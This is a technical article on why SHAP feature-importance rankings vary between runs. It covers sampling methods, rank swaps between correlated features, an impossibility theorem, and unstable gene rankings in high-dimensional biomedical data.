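Summarizing the background data with K-means takes less computation, and SHAP's documentation suggests it for larger problems. K-means groups similar rows and replaces each group with one representative, weighted by the group's size. In the multiplicity study, this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But the summary can give a different answer from the full data. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 (default) for anyone with more than three late payments and 0 otherwise, and four background applicants have 0, 0, 0 and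 8 late payments. The model's average output for them is 0.25. If K-means puts all four in one group, their mean is 2 late payments. The software rounds this to the nearest observed value, 0, so the model outputs 0.

Hwang and colleagues measured this effect by comparing each method with explanations that used the full training data as background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top-3 set differed from the full-background set in 89% of comparisons with K-means, but only 6% with random rows. The figures for neural networks are harder to interpret because the model's output sometimes differed between the two sets of runs. K-means makes sense if the analyst wants to compare a prediction with a few typical cases, but it is a poor way to approximate a comparison with the whole population, and its stable results can hide the error.

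### Choosing coalitions without chance

Researchers had proposed several ways to reduce coalition noise before 2025. Kelodjou and colleagues changed the order in which Kernel SHAP evaluates coalitions. Their version, ST-SHAP, completes each group of coalitions before moving to the next and samples only from the first group too large for the remaining budget. In the example with 15 features, it evaluates all 910 coalitions with exactly three features present or exactly three absent, then samples only 50 from the next group. With a budget of exactly 30, 240 or 1,150 coalitions, it doesn't need to sample, so repeated runs give identical values as long as the background stays the same.

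The version that needs the least computation uses only the first group. It averages the effect of adding a feature when nothing else is known and the effect of removing it when everything else is known, then shifts all the values by the same amount so that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average. It ignores a feature's effect when only some of the others are known. Kelodjou and colleagues describe the resulting rankings as almost the same as those from exact SHAP values, but the average Kendall correlations ranged from 0.64 to 1.00. The lowest, for a random forest on credit-card data with 23 features, means that about 18% of feature pairs were in the wrong order. Every run would make the same mistakes, so comparing runs wouldn't reveal them.

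Aanes samples coalitions without replacement and uses the bootstrap to estimate how much uncertainty the remaining randomness causes in the SHAP values.

### Sampling until the ranks are settled

A fixed number of samples can be more than needed to rank a feature with a clear lead, but too few to rank two that are almost tied. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, therefore test the ranking itself. Their first method uses already calculated SHAP values and estimates of their sampling variance. It tests whether the top feature is really more important than all the others, then whether the second is more important than all those below it, and stops at the first rank it can't confirm.

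They tested this on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 predictions from each and 50 repetitions per prediction. The error rate never exceeded the chosen limit. The results also show that one calculation can confirm little of a ranking. On German Credit, with a 5% error limit, the method couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions. With a 20% limit, it confirmed a median of two ranks.

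Their second method, StableSHAP, keeps sampling until it can confirm the top $k$. When two features are too close to call, it estimates how many samples each one needs:

$$n'=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2\left(\tilde\sigma_i^2+\tilde\sigma_j^2\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the error limit, $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is the corresponding cutoff of the normal distribution, and $\tilde\sigma_i$ and $\tilde\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of single samples. With a 10% error limit, a gap of 0.02 and standard deviations of 0.20, each feature needs about 540 samples. If the gap is 0.002, each needs about 54,000. No number of samples is enough for an exact tie, so the method also needs a maximum sample count.

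StableSHAP draws separate samples for each feature, so it can discard and replace only the samples for uncertain features. Kernel SHAP estimates all features from the same coalitions, so Goldwasser and Hooker designed SPRT-SHAP for it, which adds to the existing sample. Testing repeatedly until a result becomes significant would normally produce too many false positives, so SPRT-SHAP requires stronger evidence. As a result, it often uses up its allowed samples before it can confirm a ranking. In nine of ten combinations of dataset and error limit, it failed to confirm the order of the top five features for at least some of the predictions.

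## Why correlated features swap ranks

More sampling can settle the order of two features within one model, but it can't prevent the order from changing when the next training run produces a different model. This is a particular problem when two features carry nearly the same information, because models that use them very differently can predict about equally well.

### Near-equivalent models

Models are near-equivalent if their errors are within a small tolerance of the best achievable error. A group of such models is called a Rashomon set.

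Suppose an outcome equals $a+b$ plus noise with variance 1, where $a$ and $b$ each have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. The best model is $a+b$. Moving some weight $\delta$ from $b$ to $a$ gives $(1+\delta)a+(1-\delta)b$, and raises the mean squared error by

$$2\delta^2(1-\rho).$$

With $\delta=0.5$, $a$ becomes three times as important as $b$. If the features are uncorrelated, the error rises from 1 to 1.5, which would show up on almost any test set. If their correlation is 0.98, the error rises only to 1.01. The opposite model, $0.5a+1.5b$, has the same error, so we can't choose between the two by accuracy.

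Correlation also makes the two weights harder to estimate. When least squares fits them to $n$ rows with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the weights has variance $2\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho))$. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.98$, it would take 50 times as many rows to estimate the difference as precisely as for uncorrelated features. If the columns are identical, as in the models $2a+b$ and $a+2b$, the difference can't be estimated from any number of rows.

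### The first split in boosted trees

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that boosting makes a feature's chance advantage in the first tree last through later trees. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are almost interchangeable, but splitting on $a$ happens to reduce the error slightly more in the rows used to train the first tree. The tree therefore uses $a$. This removes part of the signal that the two features share, and the next tree is fitted to what remains. They argue that $a$ keeps a slight edge in the later trees and accumulates most of the splits. In another run, the first tree may split on $b$, and $b$ then accumulates most of the splits instead.

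Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for the size of this effect. Feature $b$ can be written as $\rho a$ plus a remainder with variance $1-\rho^2$. If $a$ takes all the signal it shares with $b$, only the remainder is left for $b$. They assume that $T$ trees then divide their splits between the features in the proportion 1 to $1-\rho^2$:

$$n_a=\frac{T}{2-\rho^2},\qquad n_b=\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}.$$

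If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio of the two importances is

$$\frac{I_a}{I_b}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At $\rho=0.9$, 100 trees would give about 84 splits to $a$ and 16 to $b$, a ratio of 5.26.

The weak step is the assumption that boosting keeps choosing $a$ over $b$. If the first tree had captured all of $a$'s signal, later trees would gain nothing by using $a$ again. A simpler form of boosting shows what could happen instead. In each round, it adds a little weight to whichever feature has the higher covariance with the remaining error. Each unit of weight on $a$ lowers $a$'s covariance by 1 and $b$'s by $\rho$, so adding weight to $a$ gradually removes its advantage over $b$. If the two features start with equal covariances, the algorithm alternates between them.

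Suppose $\rho=0.9$ and, in the training sample, $a$ happens to have a covariance of 1.91 with the outcome and $b$ a covariance of 1.89. The model uses only $a$ until its weight reaches $0.02/(1-\rho)=0.2$. It then alternates between the two features, and the final weights are 1.1 for $a$ and 0.9 for $b$. At $\rho=0.98$, the same difference of 0.02 means that $a$ reaches a weight of 1.0 before the model uses $b$, and the final weights are 1.5 and 0.5. The gap doesn't keep growing in this version, but a difference of about 1% in the sample still makes one feature three times as important as the other. Another sample could just as easily give $b$ the larger weight.

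Caraker and colleagues counted the splits in real XGBoost models with groups of five correlated features. The table compares the formula's ratio with the measured ratio of splits on the first feature used to splits on the others in its group.

| Correlation | Formula | One-split trees | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
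| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the measured ratio for one-split trees is 1.99, far below 5.26. One reason is that a single split only separates high values from low ones, which captures at most $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Caraker and colleagues therefore change the formula to $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, with a fitted $\alpha$ of 0.60 for one-split trees. The revised formula gives 1.95 at a correlation of 0.9 and approaches 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1, whereas the original grows without limit. For trees of depth 10, the measured ratio is already 2.23 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of it must have another cause.

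The ratio measures how far apart the two features are within one model, not how often they swap. If each is equally likely to lead, two runs rank them in different orders half the time, whether the ratio is 2 or 5. But a larger ratio can make each swap move the features more places in the ranking. Suppose $a$ and $b$ have a combined importance of 0.40 and a third feature always has 0.20. With a ratio of 2, the leader has 0.27 and the other has 0.13, so $a$ moves between first and third place.

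There is some evidence that the lead does grow in real trees. In the first-mover study's simulations, the leading feature's share of its group's importance rose steadily as the model added trees. Weaker evidence comes from the study's single models with about 15,000 trees, whose rankings were less stable than those of ordinary tuned models. At $\rho=0.9$, the average Spearman correlation was 0.938 for the large models and 0.958 for the tuned ones. But the gap was almost as large when the features were uncorrelated (0.955 and 0.972). The large models' typical prediction error was also about 20% higher at $\rho=0.9$, so overfitting could explain much of their instability.

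### Lasso, random forests and neural networks

Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group only if the penalty is strong enough. Caraker and colleagues assume it always does, so they give lasso an infinite ratio at any positive correlation. In the sample above, the covariances are 1.91 and 1.89 and the correlation is 0.9. Suppose lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With $\lambda=1$, it keeps both features, with weights of 0.57 and 0.37. It drops $b$ only when $\lambda$ reaches 1.71, and drops $a$ as well at 1.91. When the correlation is higher, a weaker penalty is enough to drop one feature. With covariances of 1.99 and 1.97 and a correlation of 0.98, lasso drops $b$ at $\lambda=0.99$.

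A random forest builds its trees independently, so a feature that one tree favours has no advantage in the next. Suppose each of 100 trees favours $a$ or $b$ with equal probability. A typical result is 55 trees to 45, a ratio of 1.22. With 10,000 trees, it is about 5,050 to 4,950, a ratio of 1.02. Adding trees brings the two importances closer together, but which one is slightly larger still depends on chance.

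The first-mover study shows that a forest's feature ranking can be stable overall even when its top features change. When features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests' full rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.978, but their average top-five overlap score was only 0.375, compared with about 0.55 for single tuned XGBoost models. The forests also predicted much less accurately, so this isn't a comparison of equally good models.

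Neural networks have no general ratio, because the result depends on the architecture and the initial weights. In a linear network trained by gradient descent, the error in the sum of the weights of $a$ and $b$ fades $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times as fast as any initial imbalance between them. That factor is 19 at a correlation of 0.9 and 99 at 0.98. Training can therefore produce good predictions long before it removes the imbalance.

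### The impossibility theorem

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues prove that no single ranking can resolve this conflict. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts $a$ above $b$ whenever the model gives $a$ more importance.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

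By the theorem, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to every model if one acceptable model gives $a$ more importance than $b$ and another gives $b$ more than $a$.

A complete ranking has to put one of the two features ahead of the other. Suppose it puts $a$ ahead of $b$. Since the ranking is stable, it also puts $a$ ahead for the second model. But the second model gives $b$ more importance, so the ranking isn't faithful to it. If the ranking puts $b$ ahead instead, it is unfaithful to the first model in the same way.

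This follows almost immediately from the assumption that the models disagree, as acknowledged in the paper's appendix. It is harder to show when they disagree. Caraker and colleagues do so for features that play exactly interchangeable roles in the data. If a model gives two such features unequal importance, swapping those inputs produces a model that has the same expected error but ranks the two features in the opposite order.

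Uncorrelated features can swap ranks too. If $a$ and $b$ are unrelated and equally important, $1.1a+0.9b$ and $0.9a+1.1b$ have equal errors and opposite rankings. Correlation allows models with nearly equal errors to differ much more, so they can rank two features in opposite orders even when the features' true effects differ.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often rankings change. It applies even if only one acceptable model in a million disagrees with the rest. The paper's statement that ranking correlated features is a "coin flip" requires the stronger assumption that training is equally likely to favour either feature.

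Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof assumes only that the two conflicting models exist. They also verified the ratio $1/(1-\rho^2)$, but this proof takes the split counts and their proportionality to importance as axioms, and it doesn't show that boosted trees satisfy them. The measured ratio was 1.99, so the split-count formula is a poor approximation for one-split trees at high correlation. Importance is also only approximately proportional to split count. On the breast cancer data, importance per split had a coefficient of variation of 35% for one-split trees and 66% for trees of depth 6.

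An analyst therefore has to give up one of the three properties, for example by averaging importance across models and reporting close pairs as ties.

### How often correlated features swap

In their main synthetic experiment, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on 20 features in four groups of five. At a correlation of 0.9, features in the same group changed order in 48% of pairs of models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Features in different groups changed order in less than 2%.

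But in another experiment in the same paper, with ten features and 1,000 rows, the flip rate was only 18.7% at the same correlation. Different definitions of a flip can't fully explain the difference, because even if 18.7% is the share of single runs that reverse the average order, two runs would disagree at most 30% of the time. Another possible reason is that the first experiment drew new data for each model and the second did not. In a fixed dataset, one of two equally important features usually has a small advantage by chance, which would make it rank higher more consistently across seeds.

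In the breast cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area (the largest values among a sample's cell nuclei) had average importances of 0.940 and 0.901, with a gap-to-noise ratio of about 0.15. The normal approximation predicts that 44% of single runs would reverse the average order, so their flip rate of 48% is what such a small gap should produce. Other pairs show that correlation alone is a poor guide:

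| Feature pair | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

These experiments changed the split with each seed. The first-mover study kept the breast cancer split fixed, but each run chose the best of 30 XGBoost models with different settings. The resulting rankings had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.38, compared with a Kendall correlation of about 0.83 in the earlier experiment with fixed settings, so choosing new settings each time probably made the rankings much less stable. An analyst who repeats the tuning as well as the training should expect larger rank changes.

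Caraker and colleagues also tested every combination of seven synthetic datasets and seven model seeds, with a correlation of 0.9 in the data. For tuned single models, the model seed accounted for 41% of the total variation in importance, the dataset for 38%, and their interaction and remaining noise for 22%. Switching between near-equivalent models therefore changed importance about as much as using new data.

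Swaps can also change the explanation a person receives. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five income features, such as salary and bonus, correlated at 0.7. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection was not the same in all 25 XGBoost models. An applicant is included in the 43% even if the reason differed in only one model, so the chance that it differs between any two particular models could be much lower.

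### The survey of 77 datasets

In the survey mentioned earlier, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. In 52 of those 71 (73%, or 68% of all the datasets), at least one of these pairs had a flip rate above 10%.

With 20 models, a flip rate above 10% means that at least three models reversed the majority order. The paper gives the survey's power to detect a pair at this threshold as both 60% and 32%. By its own calculations, 32% is correct for a pair whose true reversal rate is 10%, while 60% applies to a true rate of 15%.

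Caraker and colleagues describe 68% as a conservative lower bound because the survey would miss many borderline pairs. But the survey could also overestimate, because a pair whose true rate is below the 10% cutoff can cross it by chance. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of doing so. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they behaved independently, there would be a 90% chance that at least one crossed the cutoff. Pairs that share features aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration. The cutoff is also a convention, and a different one would change the result.

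The survey counts a dataset as unstable even if the only unstable pair is near the bottom of the ranking, and it didn't compare correlated pairs with uncorrelated ones. It therefore shows that many datasets contain a correlated pair whose order changes, but not that correlation caused the change or that the top-ranked features are affected.

### Correlated features that keep their order

If features swap ranks often only when they are both correlated and similarly important, correlated features with clearly different importance should keep their order. Caraker and colleagues tested this on 32,581 loans that they describe as Lending Club data. The correlation was 0.86 between age and length of credit history, 0.58 between loan amount and its share of income, and 0.50 between interest rate and previous default. None of the three pairs was unstable. Age, for example, was about three times as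 important as length of credit history.

This shows that correlation does not always make rankings unstable, but it is a weaker test of the explanation. The importances come from the same kind of models as the flips, and a large gap relative to the noise necessarily means few flips. With so many rows, even a small predictive advantage could lead the models to choose the same feature for the early splits in almost every run. The threefold difference might then partly reflect how boosting concentrates importance, rather than how much information each feature contains.

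Simulation provides a better test because researchers can set the true effects in advance. Caraker and colleagues simulated an outcome with two correlated features and varied the difference between their effects while keeping the average effect at 1. At a correlation of 0.9, the flip rate was about 50% when the effects were equal and zero when they were 1.5 and 0.5, which supports the explanation.

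Between those extremes, the paper's results conflict. For effects of 1.1 and 0.9, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero. For effects of 1.25 and 0.75, the figures are 40% and zero. The paper concludes from the second table that rankings become stable suddenly once the effects differ enough, but the first table shows a gradual change. The experiments therefore don't establish how large the difference must be for rankings to be stable.

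### Does conditional SHAP help?

As the earlier two-feature example showed, conditional SHAP gives identical columns the same value in every model, so they can't swap ranks. When columns are only highly correlated, it narrows the gap between their values, but they can still swap ranks.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. For a row with $a=b=1$, the difference between their conditional SHAP values is $1-\rho$ times the difference between their ordinary SHAP values. At a correlation of 0.9, the model $2a+b$ has ordinary values of (2, 1) and conditional values of (1.55, 1.45). For $a+2b$, the conditional values are (1.45, 1.55). The two features still swap ranks, but their conditional values stay close together, so they are less likely to move past other features. If a third feature had a value of 1.7, it would rank first in both models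 under the conditional definition, but second under the ordinary one.

Caraker and colleagues prove a corresponding result for conditional values. If two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles, any model that gives them unequal conditional values has an equally accurate counterpart that ranks them in the opposite order. Their experiment uses the SHAP package's "interventional" mode, which follows the ordinary definition, so it doesn't test conditional SHAP. In the first-mover study, they list conditional SHAP as a question for future experiments.

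Whether to use conditional values also depends on what the analyst wants to explain. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst et al., 2020) distinguishes between explaining a model and explaining a real-world phenomenon. If several genes carry the same information about a disease, a scientist may want to treat them as equally important, while an engineer checking a model needs to know which of them the model uses. Conditional SHAP is closer to the scientist's purpose, but, as described earlier, it is hard to estimate and can credit a gene that the model ignores.

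### Does removing redundant features help?

If an analyst keeps worst perimeter and drops worst area, the two can no longer swap ranks. But this changes the model and may lose useful information, because even features with a correlation of 0.98 are not identical. Principal component analysis also prevents these swaps by combining correlated features into uncorrelated ones, but the combinations are harder to interpret than the original measurements.

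Removing features can also hide the instability without fixing it. If the analyst keeps whichever feature looks more important in the training data, another split may reverse the choice. A rule that ignores the outcome, such as keeping the cheaper or more reliable measurement, avoids this. Even then, the result isn't evidence that the retained feature matters more than the one removed.

The number of redundant features also affects the rest of the ranking. Catav and colleagues give an example in which an outcome occurs when $f_1$ is present together with at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$. They use Shapley values to divide the information that the features provide about the outcome, which gives $f_1$ 0.65 and $f_2$ and $f_3$ 0.15 each. After three copies of $f_1$ are added, $f_1$ and its copies get 0.15 each, while $f_2$ and $f_3$ rise to 0.18 and move to the top. The outcome is the same, and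 no random choice is involved. A researcher who measures one biological mechanism in several ways could therefore make each measurement look less important.

Catav and colleagues propose an alternative score, equal to the largest gain in predictive power that a feature provides when added to any set of other features. In the example, $f_1$ and all its copies score 0.75, and $f_2$ and $f_3$ score 0.25, however many copies there are. However, the score measures the information in the data rather than the behaviour of a particular model. Calculating it exactly can require evaluating every subset of features. With a small sample, the largest of many estimated gains would also tend to be too high by chance.

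## Why gene rankings change so much when features far outnumber samples

The Golub leukaemia data, a standard test case for gene-expression classifiers, has 72 samples and 7,129 features. Each feature comes from a probe, a short piece of DNA that detects how active a gene is. The task is to distinguish 47 cases of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) from 25 cases of acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). Xiang and colleagues trained XGBoost on three splits of this dataset and got perfect macro F1 scores (F1 averaged over the two classes) but three different lists of top genes. They describe using a fixed seed for the models, so the splits probably caused the differences.

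### Equal accuracy with different genes

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. If each split held out 15 samples, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would get all of them right about 21% of the time. The three models may therefore differ in accuracy as well as in the genes they use.

Equally accurate models can use very different genes, because accuracy depends only on the predictions. Suppose one gene's average activity differs between the two leukaemias by four standard deviations. A cutoff halfway between the averages classifies 97.7% of samples correctly. Adding together a hundred unrelated genes that each differ by only 0.4 standard deviations gives the same accuracy, because the difference in their sum is 100 times as large as for one of these weaker genes, while the standard deviation is only ten times as large.

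In *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling*, Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2025) found this kind of redundancy in real data. They trained models to distinguish breast tumours from healthy tissue using 1,384 samples and 14,373 genes. For most of the models, they ranked the genes with integrated gradients, which, like SHAP, divides a prediction among the input features. When they retrained the models on only the 100 lowest-ranked genes, accuracy was as high as with all the genes.

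About 90% of the genes differed significantly between tumours and healthy tissue. With this many samples, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations is statistically significant, so many of these genes may be weak predictors on their own. But a model can combine thousands of them, and telling a tumour from healthy tissue is also easy. When the models had to distinguish five breast cancer subtypes, the lowest-ranked genes did slightly worse than the top-ranked ones.

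### Why the top places change hands

With thousands of genes, some will look useful by chance. If none of the 7,129 genes were related to the type of leukaemia, a test with a cutoff of $p=0.001$ would still flag about seven of them. In a training set of 37 ALL and 20 AML samples, the largest chance difference between the two types in any gene would typically be about 1.1 standard deviations, so an informative gene with a difference of that size would not stand out.

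A new split doesn't reliably reveal these chance associations, because about 45 of the 57 training samples stay the same. Only data from new patients can show that an association was accidental.

The best gene is also less likely to rank first when there are many other genes. Suppose its true usefulness is one unit higher than every other gene's, and each gene's measured usefulness varies independently between training sets with a standard deviation of one unit.

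| Number of rivals | Chance that the best gene ranks first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.08 |

The gap and the noise are the same in every row. With 100 competing genes, chance variation in the training set will almost always favor at least one of them. Real genes are often correlated, so 100 genes may act like a smaller number of independent competitors. But correlation also makes it easier for models to shift weight from one gene to another, as with the correlated pairs discussed earlier.

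Tree models can turn these small differences into large changes of rank because they use few genes when there are few samples. In Xiang and colleagues' XGBoost models, each tree draws on 80% of the training samples and 60% of the genes, so even the best gene is unavailable to 40% of the trees. Training also runs out of useful branches early. XGBoost gives each sample a weight of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its current predicted probability, and by default it rejects any branch whose weights add up to less than 1. Each tree trains on about 16 AML samples. When the predicted probability of the correct class reaches 93% for each of them, their weights add up to only about 1, and beyond that point no tree can put them in a branch of their own.

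When Xiang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 bootstrap samples, most genes ranked below eighth contributed little or nothing. Bontonou and colleagues' XGBoost model for breast tumours used only 22 of the 14,373 genes. That number depends on the settings. Bontonou and colleagues used a learning rate of 1, ten times the rate Xiang and colleagues used, which lets a model fit the data with fewer trees.

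If a gene ranks third in one run and the next run uses a similar gene instead, the first gene's importance drops to zero and it falls into a tie with more than 14,000 others. Its average rank in that tie is about 7,200th, even though it is as informative as before.

These ties can also make unstable rankings look stable. Suppose two runs each use 22 of the 14,373 genes, with none in common. If the software leaves tied genes in column order, Kendall's correlation between the two full rankings is still about 0.99, because nearly all pairs consist of two genes that neither run used. Overlap between the top genes is a much better measure, and it needs almost no correction for chance, since two random sets of ten from 7,129 genes share only 0.014 genes on average.

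### Replacing a single sample

Łukaszuk and Krawczuk (2024), in *Importance of feature selection stability in the classifier evaluation*, measured how many samples have to change before a model selects different genes. They used seven gene-expression datasets with 101 to 289 samples and 12,620 to 54,675 features. Their training sets differed by a fixed number of samples, from 1 to 20. They compared four types of classifier and adjusted each to select about the same number of genes, between 20 and 60 depending on the dataset.

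Replacing a single sample could change the selected genes. Stability fell fastest over the first few replacements and then levelled off. Accuracy hardly changed, no matter how many samples differed.

Łukaszuk and Krawczuk scored stability by the share of selected genes that two models had in common, with a small correction for chance. Across the seven datasets, the average score over the different numbers of replaced samples ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 for logistic regression with a lasso penalty and from 0.23 to 0.51 for random forests. They didn't use SHAP to select the genes, but took those with nonzero weights in the logistic regression and those with the highest built-in importance in the forest.

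Random forests did badly here, although they can give very stable SHAP rankings on small tables, such as the football data with 17 features. One likely reason is that they consider only about $\sqrt d$ of the $d$ features at each branching, which is about 234 (0.4%) when there are 54,675 features. In a forest of 100 trees, the best gene has only about a 35% chance of being a candidate at the first branching of at least one tree, so most trees have to use whichever good genes they happen to draw.

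The forest's fixed seed may also have exaggerated the effect of replacing one sample, because the same seed can select different patients when the training rows change. The low scores would then be partly due to training noise.

Logistic regression wasn't always the better choice. On the throat cancer data, its feature selection was very stable, but it had the lowest accuracy of the four classifiers.

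Victor's coral study shows how much changing one training sample can affect which features are selected. It measured 90,579 features (genes, proteins, small molecules and bacterial sequences) in 13 samples. One of its methods used a t-test to select the 325 features of each type that differed most between heat-stressed corals and the others. This method has no randomness, so the same training samples always give the same features. But when two training sets differed in one of their 12 samples, the stability index for the selected features was only 0.52 to 0.73, depending on the type. With so many features to choose from, the index is close to the share of features that the two selections have in common, so replacing one sample changed about a quarter to a half of the selection.

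### Retraining on the same samples

A larger dataset doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, especially for a single patient. In *Evaluating SHAP's Robustness in Precision Medicine*, Sobhan and Mondal (2023) trained classifiers to distinguish four breast tumour subtypes and healthy tissue, using 900 tumours and 105 healthy samples, with 13,703 genes after filtering. For one patient, they compared the top 100 genes by SHAP value over ten seeds.

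| Model | Accuracy over ten seeds | Top-100 genes that runs shared |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.15% every time | 100 |
| XGBoost | 91.6% to 92.8% | 12 to 30 |
| Neural network | 84.4% to 89.3% | 0 to 10 |

Two random sets of 100 genes would share 0.7 genes on average, so the neural networks' rankings sometimes agreed no better than chance. Nine of the ten networks had accuracies within about 1.5 percentage points of each other, so poor training can't explain most of the disagreement.

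Sobhan and Mondal suggest that logistic regression may be the better choice for finding important genes. Its lists agree perfectly across seeds because its training problem has a single best solution, but a different group of patients could still give a different list. The comparison of full lists also covers only one patient.

Another test used the same seed but trained XGBoost on all 19,962 genes instead of the filtered 13,703. Only a few of the top 100 genes stayed the same. Some of the genes the filter removed may have been useful, but filtering also changes which genes a given seed selects when XGBoost samples columns. Removing even useless genes can therefore have the same effect as changing the seed.

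They also found little overlap between the top 100 genes from normalised and unnormalised data. In one run, only 17 were the same. This is surprising, because rescaling should make little difference to decision trees. Two kinds of normalisation gave identical lists, so something other than scale, such as column order, may have differed between the normalised and unnormalised tables.

In August 2026, Claborne, Flores and colleagues reported similar problems in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, this time in neural networks that combine data on several kinds of molecules. They used two datasets of human lung cells, some of them infected with influenza. One had 60 samples and 2,507 proteins, lipids and metabolites (small molecules from the cell's chemistry). The other had 115 samples and 2,849 molecules. They trained the networks on all the training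 samples at once, so the initial weights and dropout were the only random parts of training. They calculated SHAP values with Deep SHAP.

Ten training runs gave the same molecules very different ranks. Among 351 molecules from the smaller dataset, even the eight with the best average ranks ranged from the top 1% to the middle. Some molecules that usually ranked near the bottom occasionally came near the top. A researcher who trained only one network could easily mistake one of these for a leading candidate.

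Some of this spread may come from weaker networks. To get the results for individual molecules, Claborne and colleagues added random noise features and resized the network's layers to match, which made the networks less accurate as the noise increased.

Irrelevant features can disturb the ranking of relevant ones. In noise experiments, Claborne and colleagues added up to 4,000 random features to the metabolites. When they kept the layers at their original, smaller size, the networks still predicted almost perfectly, but the ranking of the real molecules moved steadily further from the original as they added more noise. With about 45 training samples and 4,000 noise features, the noise feature that differs most between infected and uninfected cells would typically differ by about 1.2 standard deviations by chance, so a network can use it to fit the training data.

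Resizing the layers made the ranking more stable when the protein part of the network started with 128 units per layer, but less stable when it started with 512. The results therefore don't provide a rule for choosing layer sizes.

Claborne and colleagues also trained random forests on the top 10% of molecules from each network. In the smaller dataset, the average AUC was 0.98 to 1.00, compared with 1.00 when they used all the molecules. They conclude that the selected features remain useful even when the selection is inconsistent. However, they didn't compare these molecules with randomly chosen ones, which might have done just as well.

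In Victor's comparison for the corals, networks trained on 1,300 randomly selected features had an average AUC of 0.94. The average was 0.93 for features chosen by gradient saliency, which measures how strongly a network responds to small changes in each input. The selections were almost unrelated across training seeds, with a stability index between 0.00 and 0.06.

The study scored features with gradient saliency, not SHAP, after only 20 training steps. Victor concludes that the scores mainly reflected the networks' random initial weights. Longer training might have made the scores more consistent. The study is better evidence that good predictions don't validate a feature list than evidence of how much SHAP values vary.

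The paper's history also shows how easily a very small dataset can mislead. Its first three versions reported that saliency selection, combined with expert weights for the different types of molecule, made training more stable. The November 2026 version withdraws those conclusions. The original code used a single sample to decide which stage of training to keep. An AUC needs at least one sample from each class, so the code returned 0.5 every time and always tested the baseline model after just one training step.

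### A signature with a stable core

Some genes appear consistently. In *A transparent 13-gene transcriptomic candidate signature for cervical neoplastic spectrum*, Zhao and Lu (2026) studied 200 samples, 127 of them from cervical cancer or precancerous tissue. They repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times and selected genes again for each of the 50 models. Each model used 8 to 15 genes, and five genes appeared in all 50 models.

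The other eight genes in their final 13-gene signature appeared in 38% to 98% of the models. A model with only the five core genes had an AUC of 0.931, compared with 0.924 for all 13, so the other eight added little. Zhao and Lu chose the five using the same data, so this doesn't prove that the smaller set is as good, but the other genes' small contribution could explain why they were selected less consistently.

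Zhao and Lu used the boosting method glmBoost, not SHAP, to select the genes. They calculated SHAP values only for the final model, and these gave different results.

| Gene | Share of models that selected it | Rank by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| SMPD2 | 100% | 1 |
| VEGFA | 100% | 2 |
| EED | 100% | 3 |
| AKR1B1 | 100% | 4 |
| HEXA | 38% | 5 |
| FMO3 | 100% | 9 |

HEXA was the least consistently selected of the 13 genes but ranked fifth by SHAP. The SHAP ranking alone doesn't show that most of the models left it out. FMO3 appeared in every model but had a low SHAP ranking and hardly separated the two groups on its own (AUC 0.56). It may be useful mainly in combination with the other genes.

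The five-gene core may look more stable than it would in a new study. Any two training sets shared at least half of their samples, and usually about 80%. Zhao and Lu also started with data that others had already adjusted for differences between its three source studies, so the held-out samples had influenced the training data before cross-validation began. Zhao and Lu also mention a set of candidate genes from an earlier workflow. If glmBoost selected genes only from that set, and not from all 10,783 measured genes, far fewer genes could have displaced the five.

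### Gene signatures before SHAP

Researchers knew about unstable gene lists well before SHAP existed. In the 2000s, several groups developed gene signatures to predict breast cancer outcomes, and the signatures shared few genes. The groups had used different patients, measurement technologies and statistical methods, so it wasn't clear how much of the disagreement came from small samples.

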